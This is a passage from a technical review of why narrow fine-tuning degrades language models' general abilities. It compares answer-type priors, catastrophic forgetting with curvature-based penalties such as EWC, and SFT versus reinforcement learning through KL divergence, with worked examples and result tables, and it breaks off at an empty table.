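In the simplified case, the form of the answers spreads to unrelated prompts and the content doesn't, because the push toward one label over the other cancels out while the push toward using a label at all adds up. The spread should stop as the model becomes sure that entailment questions call for a label, because q then approaches one half and the push toward using a label approaches zero.

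In a real model the table K is less tidy, and answers to a related prompt can pick up some content as well as form. This would fit the improvement on the CB entailment test. The table may still be fairly stable. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites Ren and Sutherland's finding that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the same pattern, with the error term changing gradually during training.

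The formula covers one small step of plain gradient descent on one token. Real training involves hundreds or thousands of steps, usually with an optimizer that rescales the gradient. Answers contain many tokens, but the first few matter most for form because they constrain the rest. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the same formula to needless refusals, looks only at the first token for this reason. Ren and Sutherland use the framework to suggest why fine-tuning can strengthen some hallucinations, for example when a model answers one question with phrases it learned as the answer to another.

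### A toy case: the same shift on two prompts

The same change in log-odds can affect two prompts very differently, depending on how likely the narrow form was before training. As an invented example, suppose training adds 5 to the log-odds of a one-sentence answer on every prompt. If the probability of that answer was P before training, its odds were P/(1 − P), and training multiplies them by e⁵, or about 148.

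If the initial model gives a one-sentence answer 2% of the time when asked to explain how vaccines work, fine-tuning raises the odds of such an answer from 0.0204 to 3.03, and the probability from 2% to 75%. If it gives a one-sentence answer 0.01% of the time when asked for a 500-word story, the odds rise from 0.0001 to 0.0148, and the probability from 0.01% to 1.5%. A user would see the first request fail most of the time and would probably never notice a problem with the second.

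If training continues until the shift is 10, the probabilities become 99.8% and 69%. The story request was affected all along, but it needed a larger shift before the habit showed. A test with a few dozen prompts could therefore find nothing wrong after a mild run and severe damage after one twice as strong, even though both runs changed the model in the same way.

In the toy case, the log-odds of an answer type are the sum of a constant, which is the same for every prompt, and a term that depends on what the prompt asks for. The constant is the answer-type prior, the model's tendency to give that type of answer before the prompt's effect is added. The first view is that narrow training mostly changes this prior.

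### Answer-type priors in recent models

Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, measured such priors in three models that answer questions about images. The training set had 1,996 multiple-choice questions about the positions, colors, numbers and parts of things in photographs. Chodavarapu then tested the models on 1,218 true-or-false statements about where objects are, roughly half of which were true.

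Before fine-tuning, the model LLaVA-1.5-7B already answered "true" to 74% of the statements when "true" was the first option and to 98.5% when it was the second. After training on all the question types, or on every type except position, it answered "true" to between 92% and 100% in both orders. Its average accuracy across the two orders fell from 56% to about 53%. Training only on questions about position did not produce this bias.

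This is a shift in an answer-type prior, but it doesn't quite fit the first view, because the training answers were directions, colors, numbers and descriptions, and the model can't have copied "true" from them. It became more inclined to give an answer it already favored. Chodavarapu found something similar on POPE, a test that asks whether an object is in a picture, where the right answer is "yes" half the time. On the hardest version, LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of "yes" answers rose from 43% to 62%, again without any yes-or-no questions in training. Plain fine-tuning on the correct answers gave 59%, so most of the shift did not depend on the extra loss terms Chodavarapu was studying.

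The other two models didn't develop the bias toward "true" under the same training. LLaVA-NeXT-7B started with a different prior and chose the first option about 80% of the time. Idefics2-8B gave the same answer in both orders for 93% of the statements. On a separate test of spatial relations, Idefics2-8B was initially nine points more accurate with one option order than the other, and fine-tuning removed that difference. Narrow training can therefore strengthen a prior, weaken it or leave it unchanged, and the initial model seems to matter as much as the data.

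Such priors also complicate measurement. LLaVA models appeared to lose 6 to 14 points on the true-or-false test when the options were given only in their usual order. When Chodavarapu asked each question twice, once with the options in each order, the loss for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 3 points.

### Narrow training that still gave suitable answers

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on poems mostly doesn't answer other requests with poems, as it would if it simply applied the form of its training answers everywhere. They started with two base models, which had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned, and trained each on one narrow task at a time. They then gave the models a broad range of requests and had a language model compare their answers with those of the same base model trained on 1,030 varied examples of good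 answers. A win rate of 50% would mean that the two models' answers were equally good.

| Narrow training set | Examples | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

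When asked how US states got their names, the models trained on poems, mathematics and Python all answered in ordinary prose or lists. The recipe model gave a list with hyphens, like the ingredient lists in its training data, but the items were states and the origins of their names. Only the chess model wrote out a game instead of answering.

Hewitt and colleagues looked more closely at the mathematics model and found that when a request resembled the training problems, the answer copied their style and notation. Most other answers were in a suitable style and copied only a small part of the training format, ending with four hash signs and a number, such as "####1", because every solution in the training set ends that way.

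These results refute the simplest version of the first view, but they don't show that narrow training is harmless. The base models could barely follow instructions before training, so they had little of that ability to lose. A win rate of 24% is a large improvement for a base model, but it would be a serious decline for a chat model that started at 50%. Hewitt and colleagues also chose the length of training, between 5 and 20 passes, based on how well each model answered general requests in a separate validation set. Someone who trained for the best poems might have stopped at a point where the model answered more general requests with poetry.

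They also asked why it takes so little to make a base model follow instructions. They adjusted the token scores of Llama-2-7B with three handwritten rules, without any training. The rules make the model more likely to stop as its answer gets longer, discourage it from repeating words, and change the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts at every position. The adjusted model won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as the best narrowly trained version of Llama-2-7B. Removing the rule about stopping cut the win rate to 10.4%.

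Small changes to a base model's scores, nearly the same for every prompt, can make it follow instructions passably well. Other changes of this kind could plausibly turn a good assistant into a poor one, which supports the first view, though Hewitt and colleagues didn't test this. For example, a rule that made the model stop after its first sentence would be as simple as theirs and would ruin most letters it wrote.

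### What limits the spread

mT5 answered everything with "True" or "False", while a model trained on poems could still explain the names of states. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. They used different models, and Wang and colleagues trained with a learning rate of 0.001, against 0.00001 or less for Hewitt and colleagues, though these numbers aren't directly comparable because the optimizers also differed. Still, the evidence points to several factors that affect how widely a model applies the form it learned.

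How widely the model applies the form depends partly on how uniform the training answers are. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the chess model failed because nearly all chess games open with one of a few moves, which makes the start of every answer highly predictable. Answers of "True" or "False" are also highly predictable. Poems begin in many ways, so training on them doesn't teach the model to favor a single first token on every other prompt.

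Adding a second form of answer to the training data can also help a great deal. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 on entailment and French translation together, in the ordinary way, it scored 15.8 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.2 after entailment alone and 0.03 after translation alone. Neither task involves trivia, but with two kinds of answer in the data, a model can no longer reach a low loss by always writing the same kind, and has to use the prompt to decide. The mixture did not protect every task, since scores for summaries and translations into German stayed close to zero.

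How closely a new prompt resembles the training prompts also matters. Wang and colleagues repeated the French training with the 8-billion-weight version of PaLM, another Google model. Its trivia score fell from 44.7 to 37.1, while its score for translation into German fell from 23.9 to 3.8. Requests for German look much more like the French training prompts than trivia questions do. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, found that models trained to classify text with one-word answers kept their IFEval scores but sometimes answered the question they had trained on when the prompt contained a different one.

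Comparing only the prompts would be a mistake, though, because a model chooses each token based on everything before it, including its own answer so far. The hash signs in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment suggest that the answer so far matters. A finished answer to a question about states ends much like a finished answer to a mathematics problem, even though the questions have little in common. If this is right, habits about when to stop should spread especially easily, since every answer reaches a point where it could stop. That would help explain why the short biomedical answers affected even letters, while poetry stayed mostly within requests for poems. Nobody in these studies tested this directly, for instance by training on long and short answers to the same questions.

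Longer training answers might also teach the form less strongly, because more of their tokens carry content. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, report a related effect in models that detect biased judgments. In part of their data, the correct answer was always much shorter than the wrong one. A model trained only on yes-or-no labels learned to rely on length, and its accuracy dropped to zero on new examples where the longer answer was correct. Models that learned to write out their reasoning before the label avoided this failure. However, this shortcut involved how the model read the prompt, not the form of its reply, and the label-only model also had a different output layer. Long answers don't always prevent the problem, since the mathematics and coding models that Tang and colleagues examined also got worse at following instructions.

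## Second view: new training overwrites what the weights stored

If a fine-tuned model answers a request for a letter with one sentence, it may have learned a habit of answering briefly, or training may have damaged whatever in its weights let it write letters. Research on continual learning, which trains one network on a series of tasks, has mostly assumed such damage, because the old and new tasks share the same weights.

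*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* points out that many settings of a large network's weights perform a task equally well, so a setting near the old one can probably do both the old task and the new one. Ordinary training does nothing to steer the weights toward that setting.

### The cost of a change depends on its direction

Let L be the loss on some old behavior, θ the weights before fine-tuning and Δ the change that fine-tuning makes to them. For a small change,

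L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ) · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights move. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, drop the middle term, because long pretraining leaves the gradient of the pretraining loss small. This leaves

rise in old loss ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ = ½ ‖Δ‖² κ

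where ‖Δ‖ is the distance moved and κ is the curvature in that direction.

A chat model has been instruction-tuned since pretraining, so its gradient on the pretraining loss may no longer be small. The approximation still works if we measure forgetting as the KL divergence from the initial model. Shi and colleagues show that this divergence and its gradient are exactly zero before fine-tuning starts, so only the curvature term matters for small changes. H then describes how strongly small weight changes affect the model's outputs on the chosen prompts.

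In an invented example, a model has two weights, a and b, both at zero, and its loss on the old task is ½(200a² + 2b²). Raising a by 0.1 adds 1.0 to the old loss, while raising b by 0.1 adds only 0.01. The new task needs a + b to equal 0.2. Both weights count equally toward the sum, so gradient descent on the new task raises each by 0.1, and the old loss goes up by 1.01. Setting a to 0.002 and b to 0.198 would do the new task just as well and add only 0.04 to the old loss.

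Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, found that new training disproportionately changes a model's weights along the few directions to which the old task is most sensitive. Nearly 10% of the change, measured by squared length, lay along the most sensitive 0.06% of directions. That is about 160 times the share expected from a random change, and random changes barely raised the old task's loss. The overlap appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text.

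Peng and colleagues attribute this to the old training, which leaves weight matrices that pass most of their signal through a few directions. New gradients pass through the same matrices, so they concentrate in the same directions. The mathematical argument covers simplified networks without nonlinearities, and the experiments didn't use chat models, so the figure of 160 may not hold for them.

Watts and colleagues tested the curvature argument by making models less sensitive to changes in their weights before fine-tuning. Their method, sharpness-aware minimization, finds a nearby setting of the weights where the loss is higher and uses the gradient from there to update the model. They pretrained models with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on code. At the same fine-tuning loss, the pretraining loss rose by about 0.1 with this method and 0.5 without it. Using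 the method in a late phase of training OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, reduced forgetting on general benchmarks by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics. In the small models, the method helped least with Tülu-3, an instruction-following dataset, possibly because it resembles the pretraining text more closely.

### Penalties on the sensitive weights

If some changes cost much more than others, a trainer can discourage the expensive ones. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method that *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* introduced, minimizes

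L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the Fisher information for that weight, which the trainer estimates by averaging squared gradients on old data. Near a minimum of the old loss, it approximates the curvature. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, stiffer where the old task is more sensitive. In the two-weight example, a strong penalty on a and a weak one on b would steer training toward the solution that changes mostly b, which harms the old task less. Equal penalties would shrink both changes together, so they could protect the old task only by limiting what the model learns of the new one.

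In the original EWC experiments, a network learned to read handwritten digits whose pixels were shuffled differently for each task. Ordinary training on a new shuffle made it forget the earlier ones. Holding every weight equally close to its old value reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the new shuffle properly, while EWC allowed it to remember the old shuffles and learn the new one. Agents trained on sets of ten Atari games learned to play several of them with EWC, but never more than one without it.

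EWC ignores interactions between weights. If the old behavior depends only on a + b, raising a and lowering b by the same amount does no harm, but EWC penalizes both changes. A full Fisher matrix would include these interactions, but for 3 billion weights it would have 9 × 10¹⁸ entries. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that estimating and storing the full matrix is impractical for large language models. Even the simple version of EWC needs old data to estimate the Fisher values. In a recent application to language models, *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) uses 100 batches of web text for this.

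Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to LoRA in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*. Their method, LaLoRA, estimates curvature only for the small added matrices and penalizes changes from their starting values. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a base model, on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They measured forgetting by average accuracy on WinoGrande, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation). The table gives averages over three runs. For each penalty, they chose one strength to favor retention and another to give more weight to learning.

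| Method | Old abilities | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA, favoring retention | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| Equal penalty, favoring retention | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| LaLoRA, favoring learning | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| Equal penalty, favoring learning | 63.3% | 24.8% |

LaLoRA kept 4 points more of the old abilities than ordinary LoRA, and its small loss on GSM8K is within the variation between runs. Penalizing all weights equally kept slightly more of the old abilities but lowered the score on the new task by 6.4 points, as the two-weight example would suggest. With the settings that favor learning, however, the two penalties did about equally well, so using the curvature helped mainly when the penalty was strong.

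Sliwa and colleagues estimated the curvature from one batch of each of the three benchmarks they later used to measure forgetting. This overlap probably made retention easier, although estimates from WinoGrande or ARC-Challenge alone also helped on all three. None of the benchmarks tests instruction following. A weight that helps the model follow an instruction to write in lowercase may hardly matter for WinoGrande, in which case LaLoRA would leave it free to change.

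### Models that have run out of room

Sometimes a model can't hold both the old information and the new, so any setting of the weights that stores the new information loses some of the old. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per weight. By these estimates, a model with 6 million weights could hold between 12 and 22 million bits, or at most 2.7 megabytes.

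In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied models of this size near their capacity limit. They first pretrained models on mixtures of English and Spanish web text until the models stopped improving. No mixture produced a model with low loss in both languages, which shows that capacity was limited even before fine-tuning.

They then fine-tuned two models on Spanish, one pretrained on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000, or about 100 billion tokens in all. During fine-tuning, a KL penalty kept each model's predictions close to its earlier ones on text it had generated, so any remaining forgetting was less likely to be an accident of training. The lightly trained model improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The heavily trained model could improve in Spanish only by losing some of its English, and the strength of the penalty determined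 the balance between the two.

Marek and colleagues repeated the comparison with different amounts of pretraining, and with models of different sizes that had the same pretraining loss. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss in Spanish but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the small or heavily pretrained models failed to reach the target within 100 passes through the data. Larger models forgot less, as expected if they had more spare capacity.

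Spare capacity alone doesn't prevent forgetting, though. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned models on mathematical text without a penalty, even those with spare capacity forgot some of what they had learned in pretraining. Adding the penalty removed most of this forgetting and made far more difference than model size.

These experiments measure capacity only indirectly, through model size and pretraining loss, and nearly all of them used models with at most 46 million weights. Heavy pretraining may also cause forgetting by making models more sensitive to fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues found that longer pretraining with the usual optimizer had this effect, and that models of the same size and pretraining loss forgot less when they had been trained with sharpness-aware minimization. Capacity alone doesn't easily explain that difference. Some of the forgetting in Marek and colleagues' heavily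 trained models could therefore come from higher curvature of the loss, but those models' failure to reach the Spanish target under a strong penalty looks more like a lack of capacity.

Chat models are often pretrained on far more than the 20 tokens per weight used for the lightly trained model. SmolLM3 was trained on about 3,700 tokens per weight, and Marek and colleagues cite models with up to 60,000. Such models may have little spare capacity, but nobody has measured how much is left in the ones that Shi and colleagues fine-tuned.

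### Five tasks in a row

Luo and colleagues produced the best-known early evidence of forgetting in instruction-tuned language models. They trained models on five tasks in sequence: simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing questions, explaining how two sentences relate, and writing headlines. On MMLU, the original LLaMA-7B fell from 37.3% to 24.1%, no better than guessing. Four sizes of BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned model, fell from 27–33% to 24–26%.

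Earlier training on varied instructions seemed to help. Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA tuned on 52,000 general instructions, fell only from 39.3% to 29.9%. LLaMA itself started at 34.7% on the humanities part of MMLU and fell to 26.8% after training on the five tasks, but only to 30% when that training also included 10,000 of Alpaca's instructions.

These drops on a multiple-choice test look more like lost knowledge than the nearly stable MMLU scores in Shi and colleagues' study do. The training also involved at least 30 times as many example presentations as in that study, with three passes over 100,000 examples.

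Later work hasn't confirmed that larger models forget more. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 forgot much less than the half-billion-weight version, and more fine-tuning data made forgetting worse. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) also reports that larger models kept more, while small ones lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship between model size and forgetting for most abilities. Luo and colleagues' trend probably came from differences in their models' initial performance, as they suspected.

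### A few thousand short answers can't fill a model

The capacity explanation doesn't fit narrow fine-tuning sets well. Shi and colleagues' biomedical answers contain about 207,000 tokens. Even at 20 bits per token, enough to pick any item from a vocabulary of a million, the answers hold about 4 million bits. SmolLM3 has 3 billion weights and could store 6 billion bits at 2 bits per weight, so the answers would take up less than 0.1% of its capacity. Yet its instruction following collapsed within 300 training steps. If the model had needed to overwrite old knowledge to make room, its MMLU score should have fallen too, but it barely changed.

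Defenders of the overwriting view can reply that training may damage a behavior long before capacity runs out. The rise in old loss depends on how far and in which direction the weights move, not on how much information the new data contain. In the two-weight example, the model had room for both tasks, yet gradient descent raised the old loss 25 times more than necessary. The same weight change can also harm one behavior but not another, so IFEval scores could collapse while MMLU scores hold steady.

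Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, show how little training this can take. They taught small language models to label sentiment with one token, then trained them for only 128 updates to label news topics. They split the loss on the old task, like the True/False loss discussed earlier, into one part for the probability of giving any of the old labels and another for the choice between those labels. The probability of giving an old label fell in all 18 runs, while the choice between the labels improved in 16.

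In three runs with Pythia-410M, the correct old label was never the model's most likely answer after the new training, but it still ranked above the wrong old label for 63% to 81% of the texts. A lack of capacity therefore doesn't easily explain why the models stopped giving the old labels.

Ruscio and colleagues attribute part of this damage to the optimizer's momentum, which adds a fading sum of earlier gradients to each update. In all 13 runs they analyzed step by step, the current gradient on balance protected the old labels, while the accumulated earlier gradients pushed the labels' probability down. Clearing the accumulated gradients partway through training led to a lower final loss on the old task. Some forgetting therefore depends on the path training takes and isn't necessary for learning the new task.

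The reply saves the curvature argument but makes it less specific. A habit of giving short answers is also a change in the weights that strongly affects the output on general prompts, so the quadratic formula describes a shift in the answer-type prior and damaged knowledge equally well. The formula also doesn't predict that letters and formats would be more fragile than multiple-choice answers. A rise in the old loss can't show whether the weights still hold the ability to write a letter, so other tests are needed, such as trying to restore the lost behavior.

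## Third view: the damage comes from training on text the model would not have written

A newer view than overwriting is that the damage comes from the source of the training text. It concerns how far fine-tuning moves a model's outputs, rather than its weights. Training has to change a model a lot to make it likely to give answers it would almost never have written. A smaller change may be enough when the model learns from its own answers, with some signal of which ones were good. Chen and colleagues reached a version of this view by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning, as did Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in *RL's Razor* (2025) at about the same time.

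### SFT and reinforcement learning as KL divergences

For a single prompt, let q(y) be the probability that the source of the training answers gives answer y, and π(y) the probability that the model gives it. Averaged over the source's answers, the SFT loss is the forward KL plus a constant, as mentioned earlier:

−Σ q(y) log π(y) = KL(q ‖ π) + H(q)

H(q) is the entropy of the source, −Σ q(y) log q(y), which training the model can't change.

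In reinforcement learning, each answer that the model writes earns a reward r(y). With a KL penalty for moving away from the initial model π₀, training maximizes

J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the best possible model under this objective. It is the initial model with the probability of each answer multiplied by exp(r(y)/β), then divided by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1:

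π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into J cancels the π₀ terms and leaves

J = −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z

Z doesn't depend on the model being trained, so maximizing J means minimizing the reverse KL, which averages over the model's own answers instead of the source's.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one sentence 10% of the time, correctly at length 30% of the time, and wrongly 60% of the time. Rewarding every correct answer equally multiplies the probabilities of both kinds of correct answer by the same factor, so with a weak KL penalty, the best model answers briefly 25% of the time and at length 75% of the time. If a fine-tuning set contains only the one-sentence answers, SFT trains toward a model that always answers briefly. Both models would always be right, but KL(π ‖ π₀) is 0.92 for the first and 2.30 for the second.

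Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this holds in general when answers are either right or wrong. If you sample from a model and keep only the correct answers, the resulting distribution is closer to the model, by this measure, than any other distribution that is always correct. They also show that repeated steps of reinforcement learning lead to the closest correct model even without a KL penalty, but this result relies on assumptions that neural networks don't fully satisfy.

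### A simulation with bell curves

SFT preserves less old behavior than training that minimizes reverse KL, although, as Lambert points out, the definitions of the two KL directions might suggest the opposite. Forward KL, which SFT minimizes, is called "mode-covering" because it penalizes a model for giving low probability to anything the target does often. Reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" because a model can do well by concentrating on one thing the target does and ignoring the rest.

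Chen and colleagues used a simulation to show when this expectation fails. Their ideal model is two bell curves on a line. The old curve represents prior knowledge, is centered at −3, and holds 75% of the probability. The new curve represents the target task, is centered at 3.5, and holds the other 25%. They measured learning and forgetting by how much the trained model overlaps with each curve, on a scale from 0 to 1.

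In the first experiment, the model was a single bell curve that started near the old one. By the time it had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new curve, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under forward KL, which is SFT's objective, and 0.70 under reverse KL. As expected, forward KL did slightly less damage.

They then gave the model two curves, one near the old target and a spare one at 0.5. For the same gain of 0.9, forward KL now lost 0.12 of the old overlap, while reverse KL lost almost none. The samples for forward KL all come from the new curve, so training shifts probability away from the old one. Reverse KL moves the spare curve to the new target and largely leaves the other where it was.

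The second result depends on a convenient starting point, where the spare curve already has exactly the right share of the probability and only has to move 3 units. When Chen and colleagues increased that distance to between 4 and 6, reverse KL began to cause forgetting too. The simulation gives a reason why reinforcement learning could forget less, but it doesn't show whether language models have anything like a spare curve.

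### The comparison on language models

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models, two from the Llama 3 family (1 and 8 billion weights) and two from Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion). Each fine-tuning run had one of three target tasks: following checkable instructions like those in IFEval, answering MMLU questions, or solving Countdown puzzles, which require an equation that combines given numbers to reach a target. The training sets had 10,000 to 13,000 prompts. For SFT, a Llama model with 70 billion weights wrote the answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. For reinforcement learning, a correct answer earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0.

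The table shows results for the two larger models in percentage points. The drop is an average over the other target tasks, a mathematics test and two safety tests. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Model | Target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
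| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT gained more than reinforcement learning on instruction following, but in every row it lost more on other tasks. The difference was even larger in open-ended chat. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, the Llama model's win rate fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after SFT on Countdown, and the Qwen model's fell from 36.5% to 0.4%. After reinforcement learning on the same puzzles, the win rates were 42.0% and 34.6%.

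Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in several ways, and Chen and colleagues tested two of them separately. First, they removed the KL penalty, which made little difference except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. Second, they replaced GRPO, which scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt, with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that uses the raw reward. Models trained with REINFORCE usually learned less but still forgot little. The exception was Llama trained on instruction following, which lost 7.7 points, more than twice as much as with GRPO. These results left the source of the answers as the most likely reason that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT.

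*RL's Razor* supports this with a different set of algorithms. On chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods that learn from both right and wrong answers with methods that learn only from right ones. Training on the model's own current answers reduced forgetting in both groups, while learning from wrong answers made little difference. One of the successful methods amounts to SFT on the model's latest correct answers, so the SFT loss does little harm when the answers come from the current model.

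Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which the difference appears on the trained task itself. Models learned to navigate city streets using compass directions, then had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct steps on this test from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%.

### Why a model's own answers can still do damage

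Chen and colleagues also found severe forgetting when they trained on the initial model's own answers, which should be safe if the damage comes from text the model would not have written. They sampled five answers per prompt from the initial model before training, kept the correct ones and ran SFT on them. With MMLU as the target task, these answers did more damage than the larger model's answers (Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points compared with 28.9, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 compared with 11.9). On instruction following, they did less damage (6.9 points compared with 26.2 for Llama, and 3.0 compared with 6.2 for Qwen). Neither model ever lost more than 1.6 points with reinforcement learning.

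This is a problem for the simplest form of the third view and for the proof in *RL's Razor*. By that proof, correct answers sampled from the initial model come from the always-correct distribution closest to that model, so learning that distribution should do little harm.

A likely explanation is that a few samples are a poor substitute for a distribution. If a model trained on endless unfiltered samples from itself, the first step would on average do nothing, because

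Σ π₀(y) ∇log π₀(y) = ∇ Σ π₀(y) = 0

Averaged over every answer the model could give, the pushes toward different answers cancel because the probabilities always add up to 1. They don't cancel with only up to five answers per prompt, so training makes those wordings more likely and others that were just as likely before less so. The answers also stop being on-policy after the first step, because the model has changed since it wrote them. Chen and colleagues didn't measure these effects separately.

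Fresher answers did help. Sampling new answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data let two Qwen models match or exceed ordinary SFT on the target task with mild forgetting or none. This took more passes than ordinary SFT, so the benefit didn't come from training less. SFT on answers a model had produced during a reinforcement learning run worked nearly as well as reinforcement learning itself.

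Answers sampled only once can still be useful if they cover general requests. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* trained Qwen3-8B on internal documents mixed with answers to general chat prompts. Answers from Qwen3-8B itself preserved its chat ability better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. The chat answers cover the behavior that training might damage, so they maintain that behavior rather than teach the model a new task.

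### Distance from the initial model as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues claim, more precisely, that forgetting depends on KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on prompts from the new task. If this is right, a trainer could estimate how much fine-tuning has damaged the model's ability to write letters and summaries without testing either.

The main tests of this idea used a small image network, because repeating reinforcement learning on language models hundreds of times would take too much computation. The network first learned to classify clothing and to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even. Further training covered only the digits, and forgetting was measured as the drop in accuracy on clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, and any odd digit for an odd one. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) runs used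 an arbitrary choice of correct labels, such as 0 for every even image and 1 for every odd image.

Across about 500 runs per method, a single curve relating forgetting to KL fitted both SFT and reinforcement learning, with an R² of 0.96. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well, even when weighted by Fisher information as in elastic weight consolidation (R² of 0.58). This is evidence against measuring the damage by weight movement alone, though it comes only from a small network.

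A correlation could arise because heavier training raises both KL and forgetting. To test for a causal link, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels that would move the network as little as possible and ran ordinary SFT on them. The resulting network forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. These labels did not come from the model as it trained, so text from the current model isn't strictly necessary if the target is close enough. The experiment had only ten possible labels, so samples could represent such a target well. This is much harder with long written answers.

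The relation is weaker in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and found an R² of 0.71. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks, or an R² of about 0.27 for a straight line. After MMLU training, their smallest Llama model had a lower KL when trained on its own answers than on the larger model's (39 against 48), but it had forgotten more. They estimated KL from 100 examples, so some of the mismatch may be noise.

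It is also unclear why KL on one task should predict damage to another. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no account of the mechanism. Shared weights partly explain it, since a larger change in outputs on the trained prompts generally means a larger change on others. But two models can have the same KL on biomedical questions even if one has shifted toward brevity and the other toward unfamiliar vocabulary.

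### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and it can't teach a fact that the model never gets right by chance. Many people who fine-tune a model have only a set of good answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose a way to learn from such a set while training on the model's own text. The method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), uses two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher:

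1. The student sees only the prompt and writes an answer.
2. The teacher sees the prompt together with the good answer from the training set, and an instruction to respond in its own way.
3. The teacher doesn't write anything. At each token of the student's answer, it gives the probabilities of what could come next, and so does the student.
4. A training step moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.
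5. The teacher's weights move a small fraction of the way, between 1% and 5%, toward the student's.

If x is the prompt and c the good answer, training reduces KL(π(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c)), where π(· | x) is the student and π(· | x, c) is the teacher. This is the reverse KL, but Shenfeld and colleagues report that the forward KL worked best in practice, still on text written by the student. The source of the training text therefore seems to matter more than the direction of the divergence.

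The method works only if the teacher can use the good answer without copying it. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right tool call 42% of the time unaided and 100% with the good answer in its prompt. With the answer in the prompt, the KL divergence between its outputs and the initial model's was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

The table shows accuracy on three new tasks, followed by IFEval scores, which started at 74.3% in each case.

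| New task | Before | After SFT | After SDFT | IFEval after SFT | IFEval after SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
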